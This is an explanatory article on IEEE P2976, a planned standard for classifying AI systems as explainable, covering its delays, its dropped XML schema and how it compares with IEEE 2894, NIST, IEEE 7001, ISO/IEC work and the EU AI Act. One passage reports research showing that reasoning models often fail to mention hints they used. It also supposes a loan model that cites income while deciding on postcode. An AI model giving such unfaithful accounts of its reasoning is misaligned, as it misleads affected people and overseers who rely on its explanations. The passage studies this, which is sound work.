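# IEEE P2976: a planned standard for classifying AI systems as explainable

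## What P2976 is, who runs it and how far it has got

P2976 is a project to write a technical standard for explainable artificial intelligence. It is run by the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of the engineering body IEEE that authorises and approves its standards. The standard would set the requirements an AI method, algorithm, application or system must meet to count as explainable. It would define two classes, partially explainable and fully explainable, the second of which the scope statement also calls "strongly" explainable. IEEE SA authorised the work in February 2021, but more than five years later no text of the standard is publicly available.

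P2976 is still officially active. IEEE SA's current project page, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives its status as "Active PAR", meaning that the authorisation to write the standard is in force. The page gives the approval date as 4 November 2025, when the project received a new title and a narrower scope. The scope no longer includes the XML schema, a machine-readable format that the standard was originally to contain. IEEE SA (2026) has since announced decisions dated 4 June, 20 July and 17 September 2026, none of which list P2976 as a new standard or a withdrawn project.

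The P in P2976 stands for "project", so anyone who cites "IEEE P2976" is citing work in progress. When IEEE approves a standard, it drops the P and adds the year. For example, IEEE SA (2025) listed P3311 among its new projects of 4 November 2025, and by September 2026 it had become the standard 3311-2026. It probably moved that quickly because it adopted a specification that another body had already written.

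### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is AI whose outputs people can understand, and the term also covers the methods for achieving this. IEEE's Toronto branch contrasts it with "black box" machine learning, where even an algorithm's designers cannot explain why it made a specific decision. The branch also links XAI to a social "right to explanation". A job applicant rejected by a screening program expects to know why, as does someone whose mortgage application or insurance claim has failed. The answer may help them do better next time.

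Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, divide the methods into two families. The first consists of models that are transparent by construction. A decision tree for loans, for example, reaches its result through a series of questions about matters such as income and debts, and a loan officer can follow each step. The second family is for models that people cannot read directly, such as deep neural networks. Engineers have to produce a post-hoc explanation for these, meaning one made after the fact. It may be a score for how much each input contributed to the result, or a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and that people can inspect instead.

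A post-hoc explanation can be plausible and still wrong about the model. Researchers can check its fidelity, which Xiao and colleagues mostly call faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model does. They mask the inputs that the explanation marks as important, or add noise to them, and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. If the explanation uses a surrogate model, they compare the surrogate's predictions with the original model's. They may also test stability, which is whether the explanation stays the same when the input shifts slightly or the model is retrained, and measure the extra computing time. Xiao and colleagues note that practitioners judge explanations by a set of such attributes and have no universal score. That is a problem for a project like P2976, because a standard that sorts systems into "partially" and "fully" explainable needs a rule for deciding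 which category a system belongs in.

### From authorisation to approved standard

An IEEE standard starts with a Project Authorization Request (PAR), a form that sets out the project's title, scope, purpose and expiry date. The New Standards Committee (NesCom) reviews the request and recommends whether the IEEE SA Standards Board should approve it. NesCom does the same with later requests to modify, extend or withdraw a PAR. Approval gives permission to write the standard but is not a judgment of its content, which may not have been written yet.

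A working group then writes the draft. When it is complete, the sponsoring committee sends it to ballot. IEEE SA's *Standard for XAI* (2021), the original PAR for P2976, provides for an individual ballot, in which people vote in their own name. IEEE uses entity ballots for some other projects, in which companies and other organisations hold the votes. The voters form a balloting group for that draft only. IEEE SA members interested in the subject can join, as can non-members who pay a fee, whether or not they helped write the draft. Under IEEE's rules, at least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be yes. Voters can attach comments, which the working group must answer, often by changing the text and holding another vote.

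After a successful ballot, the Review Committee (RevCom) looks at the draft and the voting record, mainly to check whether everyone followed the procedure. The Standards Board makes the final decision.

### Sponsor and participants

The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society sponsors P2976 through its own standards committee. The society's name is a little misleading to outsiders because, according to IEEE Toronto, it handles most AI matters within IEEE in practice. When IEEE Toronto wrote about the project, IEEE had 39 technical societies, and none had AI in its name. "Computational intelligence" refers to neural networks, fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms, which some in the field distinguish from AI built on crisp, binary computation.

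The IEEE Computer Society, which is separate from the Computational Intelligence Society, also develops AI standards. IEEE SA's *IEEE Computer Society / Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* gives the Computer Society's AI committee a broad remit over machine learning, algorithms and the related use of data. Three of the new standards approved from June to September 2026 came from that committee, and none came from the Computational Intelligence Society. The committee also produced IEEE 2894, a guide to explainable AI that IEEE SA approved in February 2024 and that readers can easily mistake for the outcome of P2976.

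Autilia Vitiello of the University of Naples Federico II chaired the P2976 working group when the project began and is still listed as chair on the current project page. Robert Kozma of the University of Memphis submitted the PAR while he chaired the sponsoring standards committee, which would oversee the project. The PAR lists no vice chair for the working group.

A third name comes from a source outside IEEE, the speaker biographies for a summer school in Barcelona. IDEAI-UPC's *Lecturers* (2022) describes José María Alonso-Moral of the University of Santiago de Compostela as a member of the group. At the time, he also chaired the society's task force on explainable fuzzy systems, which are programs that reason with degrees of truth, and was deputy coordinator of a European training network on explaining AI in natural language. The 2022 biography does not show whether he still takes part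 in the group.

Kozma's form, written before the work started, gave an estimate of about 20 active participants. The actual number is unknown. The working group's website has menu entries for "Members" and "Meeting Agenda & Minutes", but no member list or minutes turned up in a public search. The Computer Society's AI committee, by contrast, has a public roster with names and affiliations, including Alibaba, Huawei and several universities. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone from industry takes part in P2976. The use of an individual ballot doesn't show this either, since company employees may join and vote as individuals.

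### Planned dates and the record

The original PAR had a typical schedule, with about three years for drafting, a ballot, and about six months to address the comments before the draft went to RevCom.

| Step | Date planned in 2021 | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | | Request on 8 December 2020, approval on 10 February 2021 |
| First ballot | January 2024 | None found |
| Submission to RevCom | July 2024 | None found |
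| Expiry of the PAR | 31 December 2025 | NesCom recommendation of 22 October 2025 to extend to 31 December 2027 |
| Change of title and scope | Not planned | Approval on 4 November 2025 |

When the group was "just starting its work", IEEE Toronto expected full completion in 2025 and said that reports and drafts would appear along the way, but none has surfaced. In July 2024, the month the draft was due at RevCom, the AI Standards Hub, a British database of AI standards, still listed the project as "pre-draft" in its entry *Standard for XAI*. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the date beside the stage is 10 February 2021, so the Hub may have copied the status once at the start and never checked it again.

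By the autumn of 2025 the authorisation was about to lapse. NesCom considered two requests on 22 October, at an online meeting that Vitiello attended as a guest. The minutes (IEEE SA, 2025) list the first, to modify the PAR, under the new title, "Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems". They list the second, for two more years, under the longer old title, which began "Standard for XAI" and gave clarity and interoperability as the aims. IEEE SA repeated both entries in its list of the committee's recommendations. Both are for the same project, P2976, although a reader who searches by title could take them for two.

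NesCom recommended approval of both requests. It approved the modification in a group vote with three other projects but voted on the extension separately. It approved 28 other extensions in a single motion because the preliminary votes contained no objections and no member's comments remained unresolved. A member may have objected to the P2976 extension or asked a question about it beforehand. The minutes don't include a reason for the separate vote, but this matters little because that motion also passed without objection or abstention.

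The other 28 extensions were for projects on motor protection, submarine cables, medical devices and much else, so overruns are not unique to AI or to this group. Seven of the 28 ran only to the end of 2026, including one for the Computational Intelligence Society's own project on a markup language for fuzzy systems. The P2976 group asked for the longer term, to the end of 2027, which would be almost seven years after the project was first authorised.

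The evidence for the new expiry date is slightly weaker than the rest, because it rests on NesCom's recommendation. The Standards Board's decisions of 4 November 2025, as IEEE SA published them, include P2976 under modified PARs but have no section for extensions. The date is very probably right, because the old authorisation would have run out on 31 December 2025 and IEEE SA's current page lists the project as active.

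If the group keeps the six months that its first plan allowed between the opening of the ballot and RevCom, the ballot would have to open by about mid-2027. No public record of a ballot, ballot notice or draft was found. A ballot could still have taken place with little trace on the open web, because IEEE runs ballots through an online system for registered users and working groups commonly circulate drafts among their own participants. A successful ballot would be harder to miss, since approval by the Standards Board would turn P2976 into a numbered and dated standard.

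The *Resources* page on the group's website has the approved PAR and IEEE's general policies on copyright and patents, but no draft of the standard. The group's calendar showed no upcoming events in copies from December 2025 and late April 2026. The group also has an email list and may well do its business there.

Even the change of scope is ambiguous evidence of progress. IEEE SA will approve a draft only if its title and scope match its PAR, so working groups sometimes ask to modify the PAR shortly before a ballot. Vitiello's group may have made its October 2025 request because it had a draft and wanted the PAR to match, or because it had found the original task too large and was starting again on a smaller one.

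### How the status gets misreported

Much of the published information about P2976 is out of date, including some from IEEE. A copy of the working group's home page, IEEE SA's *P2976 XAI*, from 27 June 2026 still had the old title and scope, including the XML schema, almost eight months after the change. StandICT.eu's *Standard for XAI*, an entry in a European repository of technical standards, had the same old wording in August 2026. The entry also classifies P2976 as a "Standard" rather than a working group.

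The current project page can make the project look new. It gives only the approval date of the modified PAR, 4 November 2025, whereas IEEE SA's previous version of the page gave 10 February 2021. Someone who sees only the current page would also miss the ballot date that has already passed.

The scope adds to the confusion because it is written in the present tense, as though the standard already existed. It begins "This standard defines mandatory and optional requirements". IEEE asks for this style in a PAR because the same sentences are meant to be used in the finished standard. Databases copy them unchanged, and a reader who does not know the convention has no reason to suspect that the requirements have not yet been published.

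In a June 2026 survey of AI for wireless networks, Xiao and colleagues call P2976 "IEEE's foundational standard for XAI". The description appears in a section on the next generation of mobile networks, headed "Existing XAI Standards for 6G". According to an accompanying table, P2976 defines "explainability types, use-case classes, fidelity, and usability", and is foundational for the software controllers that manage a mobile network's radio equipment and for the applications that run on them. Xiao and colleagues are more careful in the surrounding text, where they write that standards organisations "have initiated efforts". But the table lists P2976 alongside the EU AI Act, which is law, and ISO/IEC TR 24028, a published technical report, without marking P2976 as unfinished.

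The authorised scope supports at most the first of the four items in the table, since partial and full explainability could count as types. Neither version of the scope mentions use-case classes, fidelity or usability. A draft inside the working group might define all of them, but no such text is public, so an engineer could not use P2976's fidelity requirements to build a network controller.

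## What the standard was to specify, and what was dropped in 2025

No draft of P2976 is public, so the best evidence of what it would require is the 2021 PAR, which had two goals. The first was a common method for classifying AI products as partially or fully explainable. The second was interoperability, meaning that engineers could export an AI system from one implementation and import it into another.

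### The two goals of the original request

The scope in IEEE SA's original PAR covers the "mandatory and optional requirements and constraints" for explainability, the two classes, and the XML schema. It gives no criteria for the classes, so nobody outside the group can tell where partial explainability begins or ends. The name of the upper class, "fully or strongly" explainable, makes this worse because "fully" suggests an end point that no system could exceed, while "strongly" suggests a high degree.

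"Partially" could mean several things. An explanation might cover only some parts of a system, such as the rules that combine a set of scores but not the neural network that produces them. It might account for only some decisions, or describe all of them approximately. An engineer would need to know which meaning applies before testing anything. The scope also covers any "AI method, algorithm, application or system", and within one product, some of these can be easier to explain than others. For example, a small decision tree is easy to read, but if it uses a credit score from another firm that keeps its formula secret, the application as a whole is much harder to explain.

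The PAR's purpose statement is mostly about engineers. The standard would give developers of machine learning, rule-based, neural network and other systems a "unified and high-level methodology" for classifying their products. The statement of need adds that no such method existed, that the US defence research agency DARPA had a programme on XAI, and that "numerous products" already claimed to be explainable. It also says developers were held back by their specific products, customers and conflicting interests. A single standard was meant to make the claims more orderly and improve productivity, quality and customer satisfaction. The PAR offers no evidence for these benefits, such as an example of a misleading claim or a failed attempt to move a system between implementations. It mentions a draft of four principles from NIST, the US standards institute, but sets it aside as less technical.

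The PAR lists "all end users" among the stakeholders but does not mention a right to explanation. That rationale comes from Bruno Di Stefano's IEEE Toronto article, *Artificial Intelligence vs Computational Intelligence*.

*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviews policies and standards in the EU, the US and the UK. It describes an intense debate over whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains a "right to explanation". The law entitles people to "meaningful" information about the logic of certain automated decisions, but it does not specify what type of explanation is required or how much is sufficient.

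The two rationales would also lead to different tests. A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision, preferably reasons that help them contest it or apply again. A company that classifies its product makes a claim about the whole system, which could do well on average and still not give that applicant a useful answer.

### What changed in November 2025

| Part of the authorisation | 2021 | November 2025 |
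|---|---|---|
| Title | "Clarity and Interoperability of AI Systems Design" as the aims | "Requirements and Classification" as the subject |
| Scope, first sentence | Requirements for an AI system to count as explainable | Unchanged |
| Scope, second sentence | Partially and fully or strongly explainable classes | Unchanged |
| Scope, third sentence | XML schema | Removed |
| Purpose | Interoperability and classification | Unknown |

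IEEE SA's current project page repeats only the first two sentences of the old scope, word for word. A public search did not find the modified PAR, so its purpose statement and the reasons for the change are unknown. The minutes of IEEE SA's October meeting do not give the reasons either.

The schema was the only part of the scope with an obvious link to interoperability. Its removal and the new title suggest that the group gave up that goal to concentrate on classification. This is likely but not certain, because a PAR has a separate statement of purpose, and the new one could still include the exchange of systems.

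### The schema and its precedent

XML is a text format in which named tags mark each piece of information. A schema is a set of rules for which tags a file must contain, in what order, and what kind of value each may hold. Software can check a file against the schema and reject it if it breaks a rule. Two companies that use the same schema can read each other's files without having to work out a format between themselves.

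The Computational Intelligence Society had already produced a standard of this kind, IEEE 1855, which defines the Fuzzy Markup Language for describing fuzzy systems. These systems use rules such as "if the room is cold, turn the heating up", where a room at 14 degrees might count as 0.7 cold on a scale from 0 to 1. An engineer can write down a whole system as text because it consists of a few kinds of parts, mainly variables, terms like "cold" and the rules that connect them.

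IEEE's *Standard for Fuzzy Markup Language* (2021), the PAR for a revision of 1855, still includes, as deleted text, the earlier explanation of why the language was needed. Designers often had to type versions of the same model into several software packages, because different packages were better for different parts of the work. An older international standard was meant to solve this but was not powerful enough. With the markup language, a designer can describe a controller once and run it on different hardware with little extra work.

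P2976's chair, Autilia Vitiello, was secretary of the IEEE 1855 group, with Giovanni Acampora as chair and Di Stefano as vice chair (IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine, 2017). The three also wrote the society's own account of that project. *IEEE 1855™* (Acampora, Di Stefano and Vitiello, 2016) dates the project's start to early 2011 and the standard's publication to 27 May 2016, and describes it as the first standard the society had sponsored.

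Kozma submitted the PARs for P2976 and for the revision of IEEE 1855 two days apart, and IEEE SA approved both on the same day. According to IEEE (2016), the published 1855 standard offers designers "a unified and high-level methodology" for describing interoperable fuzzy systems, and P2976's purpose statement contains the same phrase. IEEE 1855 was very probably the model for the schema in P2976, although no public document confirms this.

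Fuzzy Markup Language was an awkward model for the schema, however. A Fuzzy Markup Language file contains the fuzzy system, so another program can import and run it. The schema in P2976 was to describe "the requirements and constraints that have to be satisfied". A file that followed it would presumably have been closer to a certificate, without the architecture and learned weights needed to move a neural network to another program. Other kinds of AI would need different contents. As the PAR describes it, then, the schema would have helped more with classifying systems than with exporting and importing them. The group may have dropped it for that reason, but this is a guess.

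Even for fuzzy systems alone, the work has been slow. The revision of 1855 was due at RevCom in September 2023, but Acampora (2025), in *IEEE 1855 Standard for Fuzzy Markup Language*, conference slides from July 2025, reported that the group was still finalising version 2.0, which adds a more complex type of fuzzy system. Acampora was also looking for people and ideas to extend the language "beyond fuzzy rule-based systems". So the society was still interested in exchange formats shortly before the one planned for P2976 was dropped, but nothing public connects the two decisions.

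### An illustration: a lender's two models

This example is invented and not taken from any P2976 draft. A lender has two models for deciding on loans: a small decision tree that a loan officer can read directly, and a neural network that the lender explains with a surrogate. The lender runs the network and the surrogate on 1,000 past applications, and their decisions match on 940, so the surrogate's fidelity is 940 / 1,000 = 0.94. The tree needs no surrogate because it is its own explanation, so its fidelity is 1.

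The lender's XML records might look like this:

```xml
<explainabilityRecord>
  <system>Loan decision tree</system>
  <explanation>direct</explanation>
  <audience>loan officer</audience>
  <fidelity>1.00</fidelity>
</explainabilityRecord>

<explainabilityRecord>
  <system>Loan neural network</system>
  <explanation>surrogate</explanation>
  <audience>loan officer</audience>
  <fidelity>0.94</fidelity>
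</explainabilityRecord>
```

The part of the schema that governs the fidelity field could be:

```xml
<xs:element name="fidelity" minOccurs="1">
  <xs:simpleType>
    <xs:restriction base="xs:decimal">
      <xs:minInclusive value="0"/>
      <xs:maxInclusive value="1"/>
    </xs:restriction>
  </xs:simpleType>
</xs:element>
```

This makes the field compulsory and limits it to numbers from 0 to 1. The check would have these results for the neural network's record:

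| Entry in the fidelity field | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Accepted | Present and within the range |
| No entry | Rejected | The field is compulsory |
| 94 | Rejected | Someone entered a percentage |
| 0.99, although the test gave 0.94 | Accepted | The schema has no access to the test |

The last row shows the schema's main limit. The schema can catch an omission or a unit error, but only an auditor with the model and the test cases can catch a false figure. The schema also cannot determine whether 0.94 is high enough for a class. If the standard set a minimum of, say, 0.95 for full explainability, a programmer could add that number to the schema, but the working group would have to choose and justify it first.

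An accurate score can also mislead. Suppose the network approved 940 of the 1,000 applicants and rejected 60. A surrogate that approves everybody would agree with the network on 940 cases and score 0.94, but it would explain nothing and be wrong about all 60 rejected applicants, who are the most likely to ask for a reason. A usable standard would need rules for choosing the test cases and for reporting results separately for approvals and rejections.

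### Whether two classes can work

Nannini and colleagues found no consensus in the AI standards community on the definition of "explainable", although the lender's records depend on a shared understanding of the word. People differ over the type of explanation, its purpose and its audience. Nannini and colleagues argued that standards bodies could not yet fully write explainability standards, because researchers had not settled what a good explanation is.

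That was in 2023. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published a technical specification on "objectives and approaches" for explainability, in September 2025, although the disagreement over definitions has continued. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, still found no universally applicable definition and proposed one by combining four earlier versions. They call a system explainable if it has the means to produce an explanation of a particular matter, for a particular target group, in a particular context and with a particular goal.

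If they are right, "explainable" is incomplete without an audience, and P2976's scope mentions none. The lender's decision tree may be fully explainable to a loan officer and nearly useless to an applicant who wants to know what to change before trying again. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), Müller, Toborek and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether abalone, a type of shellfish, are old enough to harvest. Its developers want to know where it fails, fish farmers want to know why it classed one batch as not ready, auditors want to know whether it treats different populations consistently, and wholesalers want a justification of the price. One class for the whole system would hide these differences. A standard could instead attach the class to a stated audience and purpose, which is why the invented records above have an audience field. It would then have to allow the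 same product to hold several classes.

According to Nannini and colleagues, post-hoc explanation methods often have low fidelity, break down under small changes to the input and give inconsistent results. Müller and colleagues note that different methods can produce incompatible descriptions of the same model. They propose that a surrogate must match the original model on every case observed so far, and that its makers must revise it whenever a new case contradicts it. The lender's surrogate would fail this test in 60 cases, and even a surrogate that passed might not match the model on the next applicant. Leue and colleagues are stricter still. Their final definition of an explanation admits only "provably correct" information that measurably helps its audience. If P2976 adopted that definition, it would probably exclude most post-hoc explanations of neural networks, which make up much of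 what vendors now sell as XAI.

Language models are a particularly hard case. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text can look like a complete, readable explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether this text reflects how the models reach their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned doing so. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

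Those models date from early 2025 and the figures may not hold for current ones, but the problem for classification remains. Suppose the lender replaces its neural network with a language model, which rejects an applicant because of a postcode but explains the decision in three clear sentences about income. A loan officer could follow every step and still have the wrong reason. The lender also has no easy equivalent of the 0.94, because written reasoning, unlike a surrogate, does not produce separate predictions to compare with the model's. Researchers can plant hints and count how often the text mentions them, but a good score on hints might not carry over to postcodes. The system is hardly "fully" explainable, and whether it is "partially" explainable depends on whether the standard measures the readability of an explanation or its faithfulness.

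The best reply to these objections, given in the PAR, is that vendors already claim explainability and buyers have no common way to compare their claims. One vendor may mean a list of the most important inputs, and another may mean a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.94. If both had to state the type of explanation, its audience, the test and the result, the lender could choose between them before philosophers or engineers agree on a definition. Nannini and colleagues do recommend rules, with precise definitions and requirements that are specific enough to enforce but can change with the research.

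This is a good argument for common reporting rules but a weaker one for the two classes. Engineers can attach some post-hoc explanation to almost any model, so nearly every product could qualify as partially explainable unless the standard sets a demanding minimum. Nannini and colleagues warn that providers with too much discretion may choose the easiest solution and use explanations for "ethics washing", meaning to look responsible without changing much. If the upper class admits only models that people can read directly, all neural networks would fall into the lower one, and the label would do little to help a buyer choose among them unless vendors also published the figures behind it. The 2025 revision removed the only format for such information from the standard's scope.

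## How P2976 differs from IEEE 2894 and other explainability documents

IEEE 2894-2024, "Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence", is a finished document that helps a team choose methods for explaining a model and evaluate the results. P2976 is a planned standard for determining whether a system qualifies as explainable. The two are easy to confuse, partly because IEEE's website lists the guide as an "Active Standard".

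### IEEE 2894, the finished guide

The guide comes from the IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee. Lixin Fan chaired the working group, and the Standards Board approved the text on 15 February 2024, according to IEEE. IEEE (2024) lists the guide as 55 pages long and published on 30 August 2024.

The project probably began before 29 June 2023, the authorisation date on IEEE's page, which is less than eight months before approval. IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 1 August 2023, was already numbered as the ninth draft and had 51 pages. A group is unlikely to write nine drafts in a month, so the June date most likely belongs to a modified PAR, as the November 2025 date on P2976's page does.

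The full text of IEEE 2894 costs about 78 euros, but its scope, purpose and abstract are free. According to the abstract, the guide mainly covers what XAI is, which types of XAI method suit which situations, and how to evaluate performance. IEEE (2024) gives healthcare and finance as examples of uses with their own requirements for explanations.

The freely available text does not include the guide's definition of XAI or its pairings of methods and situations, but two examples can illustrate the idea. A doctor may want to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, so a method that highlights regions of an image would be suitable. The invented lender from the previous section has to give each rejected applicant a reason, which a highlighted image would not provide.

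The part on evaluation is harder to judge from the scope alone. The scope includes "measurable solutions" for evaluating AI systems in terms of explainability, but its examples are availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, which are mostly qualities of the AI system and not of its explanations. The lender's neural network could do well on all six and still be opaque. Fidelity is not among the examples, but the guide may still cover it.

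| | P2976 | IEEE 2894-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Standard | Guide |
| Sponsor | Computational Intelligence Society | Computer Society |
| Question answered | Does this system count as explainable, and in which class? | Which explanation methods suit this use, and how well do they work? |
| Output | A class, partially or fully explainable | A choice of methods and an evaluation |
| Status | Unfinished, no public draft | Published in August 2024 |

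A team could in principle use IEEE 2894 to choose and test its methods, then P2976 to classify the resulting system. No public document shows that the two working groups have planned for this. Nannini and colleagues remarked that IEEE's work on explainability is scattered across committees, as these two projects are.

### "Shall" and "may"

In IEEE's drafting rules, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. A standard contains "shall" statements, whereas a guide describes alternative approaches and leaves the choice to the reader. P2976's scope includes "mandatory and optional requirements", so its text would presumably use a mix of these verbs.

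Suppose a standard contained this sentence: "The supplier shall report the surrogate's fidelity separately for approvals and rejections." If the lender published only its overall figure of 0.94, it could not claim conformity, and an auditor could confirm this by reading the lender's report. If the sentence used "may" instead of "shall", the lender would conform whatever it published. IEEE 2894 is a guide, so a vendor that advertises a product as "compliant with IEEE 2894" is claiming very little. It could truthfully say that it used the guide to choose its methods.

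IEEE standards are voluntary, so a "shall" applies only to those who claim to meet the standard, unless a contract or a regulator requires compliance. The requirement also has to be worded precisely enough for an auditor to test, and "shall provide an appropriate explanation" is too vague for that.

### NIST's four principles

The NIST draft that the PAR cited dates from August 2020. NIST published the final version as NISTIR 8312 in September 2021, seven months after IEEE SA authorised P2976. In it, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should:

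- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation);
- do so in a form that the intended audience understands (meaningful);
- correctly reflect how it reached the output (explanation accuracy);
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough (knowledge limits).

Their example of the last principle is a bird-classification program that receives a picture of an apple. The program should report that it cannot find a bird rather than guess a species.

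The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system can satisfy it with an explanation that is wrong or unintelligible. The other three deal with quality. For example, the language model that gives income as its reason when it used a postcode meets the first two principles but fails the third. Phillips and colleagues also note that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, because a detailed explanation may reflect the system faithfully but be useless to a lay reader. Any single scale from "partially" to "fully" explainable would have to account for this conflict.

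NIST left the classification to others. The P2976 group could, for example, call a system partially explainable if it meets the first principle and fully explainable if it meets all four. The group would still need tests, and Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. The PAR's objection that the draft emphasised the "ethics and human side" applies only partly to the final version. That version organises its principles around the people who receive explanations, but it also reviews algorithms, attacks on explanation methods and ways of evaluating those methods.

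NIST also worked more openly. *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which NIST published, lists responses to the 2020 draft from respondents including the software company Workday and Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army research site. Outsiders have had no comparable chance to read and criticise a draft of P2976.

### IEEE 7001 and its graded levels

IEEE 7001-2021, "Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems", comes closest to what P2976 set out to do. IEEE (2022) describes it as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency" so that assessors can judge a system objectively. IEEE's vehicle and robotics societies sponsored it, but it also covers software such as medical diagnosis systems. It is free to read. It took five years to develop, from authorisation in December 2016 to approval in December 2021.

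The standard defines levels separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. So one product can reach a high level for investigators and a low one for users. This avoids the problem of assigning a single class to the whole system.

Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, examined an October 2021 draft of 7001 for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They found that a developer could reach the first two levels with documentation, example scenarios and interactive training material, while the higher levels called for explanations of the system's decisions. One of the draft's worked examples was a credit scoring system, similar to the lender's case. They also found that terms such as "detailed" and "appropriate" were too loose for uniform assessment,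 and that the draft did not cover the techniques a developer would need for the higher levels, some of which might be unattainable in practice.

P2976 could still fill a narrower role by setting requirements for the quality of explanations, such as a minimum fidelity and the test used to measure it. It could also classify methods and algorithms separately from the systems that use them, since its scope includes them, whereas 7001 applies to systems.

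### ISO/IEC TS 6254, a catalogue of approaches

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, define explainability in their technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This definition includes the audience, as does the one by Leue and colleagues.

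The specification first covers what different people want from explanations, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people a decision affects. It then goes through a system's life from first idea to retirement. The longest parts describe the methods and sort them by properties such as completeness, depth and the expertise of the audience. A "local" explanation accounts for a single prediction, while a "global" one describes how the model works overall. The lender's rejected applicant needs a local explanation, but an auditor who suspects that the lender treats some postcodes unfairly needs a global one as well.

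All this would be useful to the P2976 group, but the specification classifies methods and needs, not products. It offers guidance on which approaches suit which objectives but sets no threshold at which a system counts as explainable, so P2976 would have to add one. Soler Garrido and colleagues criticised an earlier draft for failing to compare how mature the methods were or discuss their known limitations. The published version has an annex headed "Concerns and limitations", which may answer part of that criticism.

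### Whether the gap still exists

According to the PAR, no standard classified AI products as partially or fully explainable. Taken literally, this still seems to be true. IEEE 2894 and the documents from NIST and ISO/IEC do not sort products into those two classes, and IEEE 7001 uses different levels.

Even in 2021, the claim was weaker than it looked. The PAR form asks about other "standards or projects with a similar scope", and IEEE SA's record of the answer lists only the NIST draft and a 2018 online post from a group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. It omits IEEE's own 7001 project, which was then four years old. Kozma may have left it out because transparency is a broader idea than explainability. But 7001 is now a finished standard with testable levels, some of which require explanations, so the P2976 group can no longer rely on the argument that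 nobody has done this before. It has to show what two classes would add to 7001.

### What P2976 could do under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the lender would have to comply. Articles 9 to 15 contain most of the technical requirements, such as those on risk management, transparency and human oversight. They are written in general terms, and standards are supposed to supply the detail.

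According to the European Commission, when a company follows a harmonised European standard, authorities are to presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. This legal advantage is called presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards come from three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, at the Commission's request. IEEE is not one of them, so even a finished P2976 would not by itself give the lender a presumption of conformity.

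Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the lender may show compliance in other ways. It could still include a P2976 classification in its technical documentation, though a regulator could find it unconvincing. The European bodies could also adopt parts of P2976. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists considering standards from other relevant organisations among the European AI committee's tasks.

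Classifying a system as "fully explainable" would not settle the legal question. Soler Garrido and colleagues concluded that the proposed Act did not require every high-risk system to be explainable, and that making them all explainable may not be technically feasible. Users must be able to interpret the output and oversee the system, but good documentation and a clear interface may be enough for that. The final Act added a right for people affected by certain decisions to obtain an explanation from the organisation that used the system. That right concerns individual decisions, so a label for the whole product would not satisfy it.

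Experts for the Joint Research Centre rated the draft of IEEE 7001 from 0 to 1 on how well it covers the Act's rules. It scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency. The transparency score is low because the Act's article on transparency is largely about instructions for use, while 7001 is mostly about understanding what a system does. A standard limited to explainability would probably cover even less of that article.

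The same report does not assess P2976 or 2894. It covers eight IEEE documents: five standards or drafts and three sets of certification criteria. The review was selective, and neither P2976 nor 2894 was finished when the report came out, so their omission is not a judgment of their quality. Soler Garrido and colleagues also describe how the planners of the European standards passed over documents that contained no requirements or were at an early stage. The lack of requirements would count against 2894, which is a guide, and the early stage would count against P2976.

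The European standards are late as well. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. Only one harmonised standard for the Act exists so far, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert records that its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The standard does not deal with explainability, as its subject is quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)іdentifies as how a provider organises and documents its work.

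Two drafts are closer to P2976's subject. The first, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The second, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN put it out for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). No standard in Luxembourg's July 2026 list of major European AI standards has explainability in its title.

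European standard-setting also has problems with openness. On 27 November 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make the process more open. Still, anyone can buy the oversight draft from DIN for about 105 euros.

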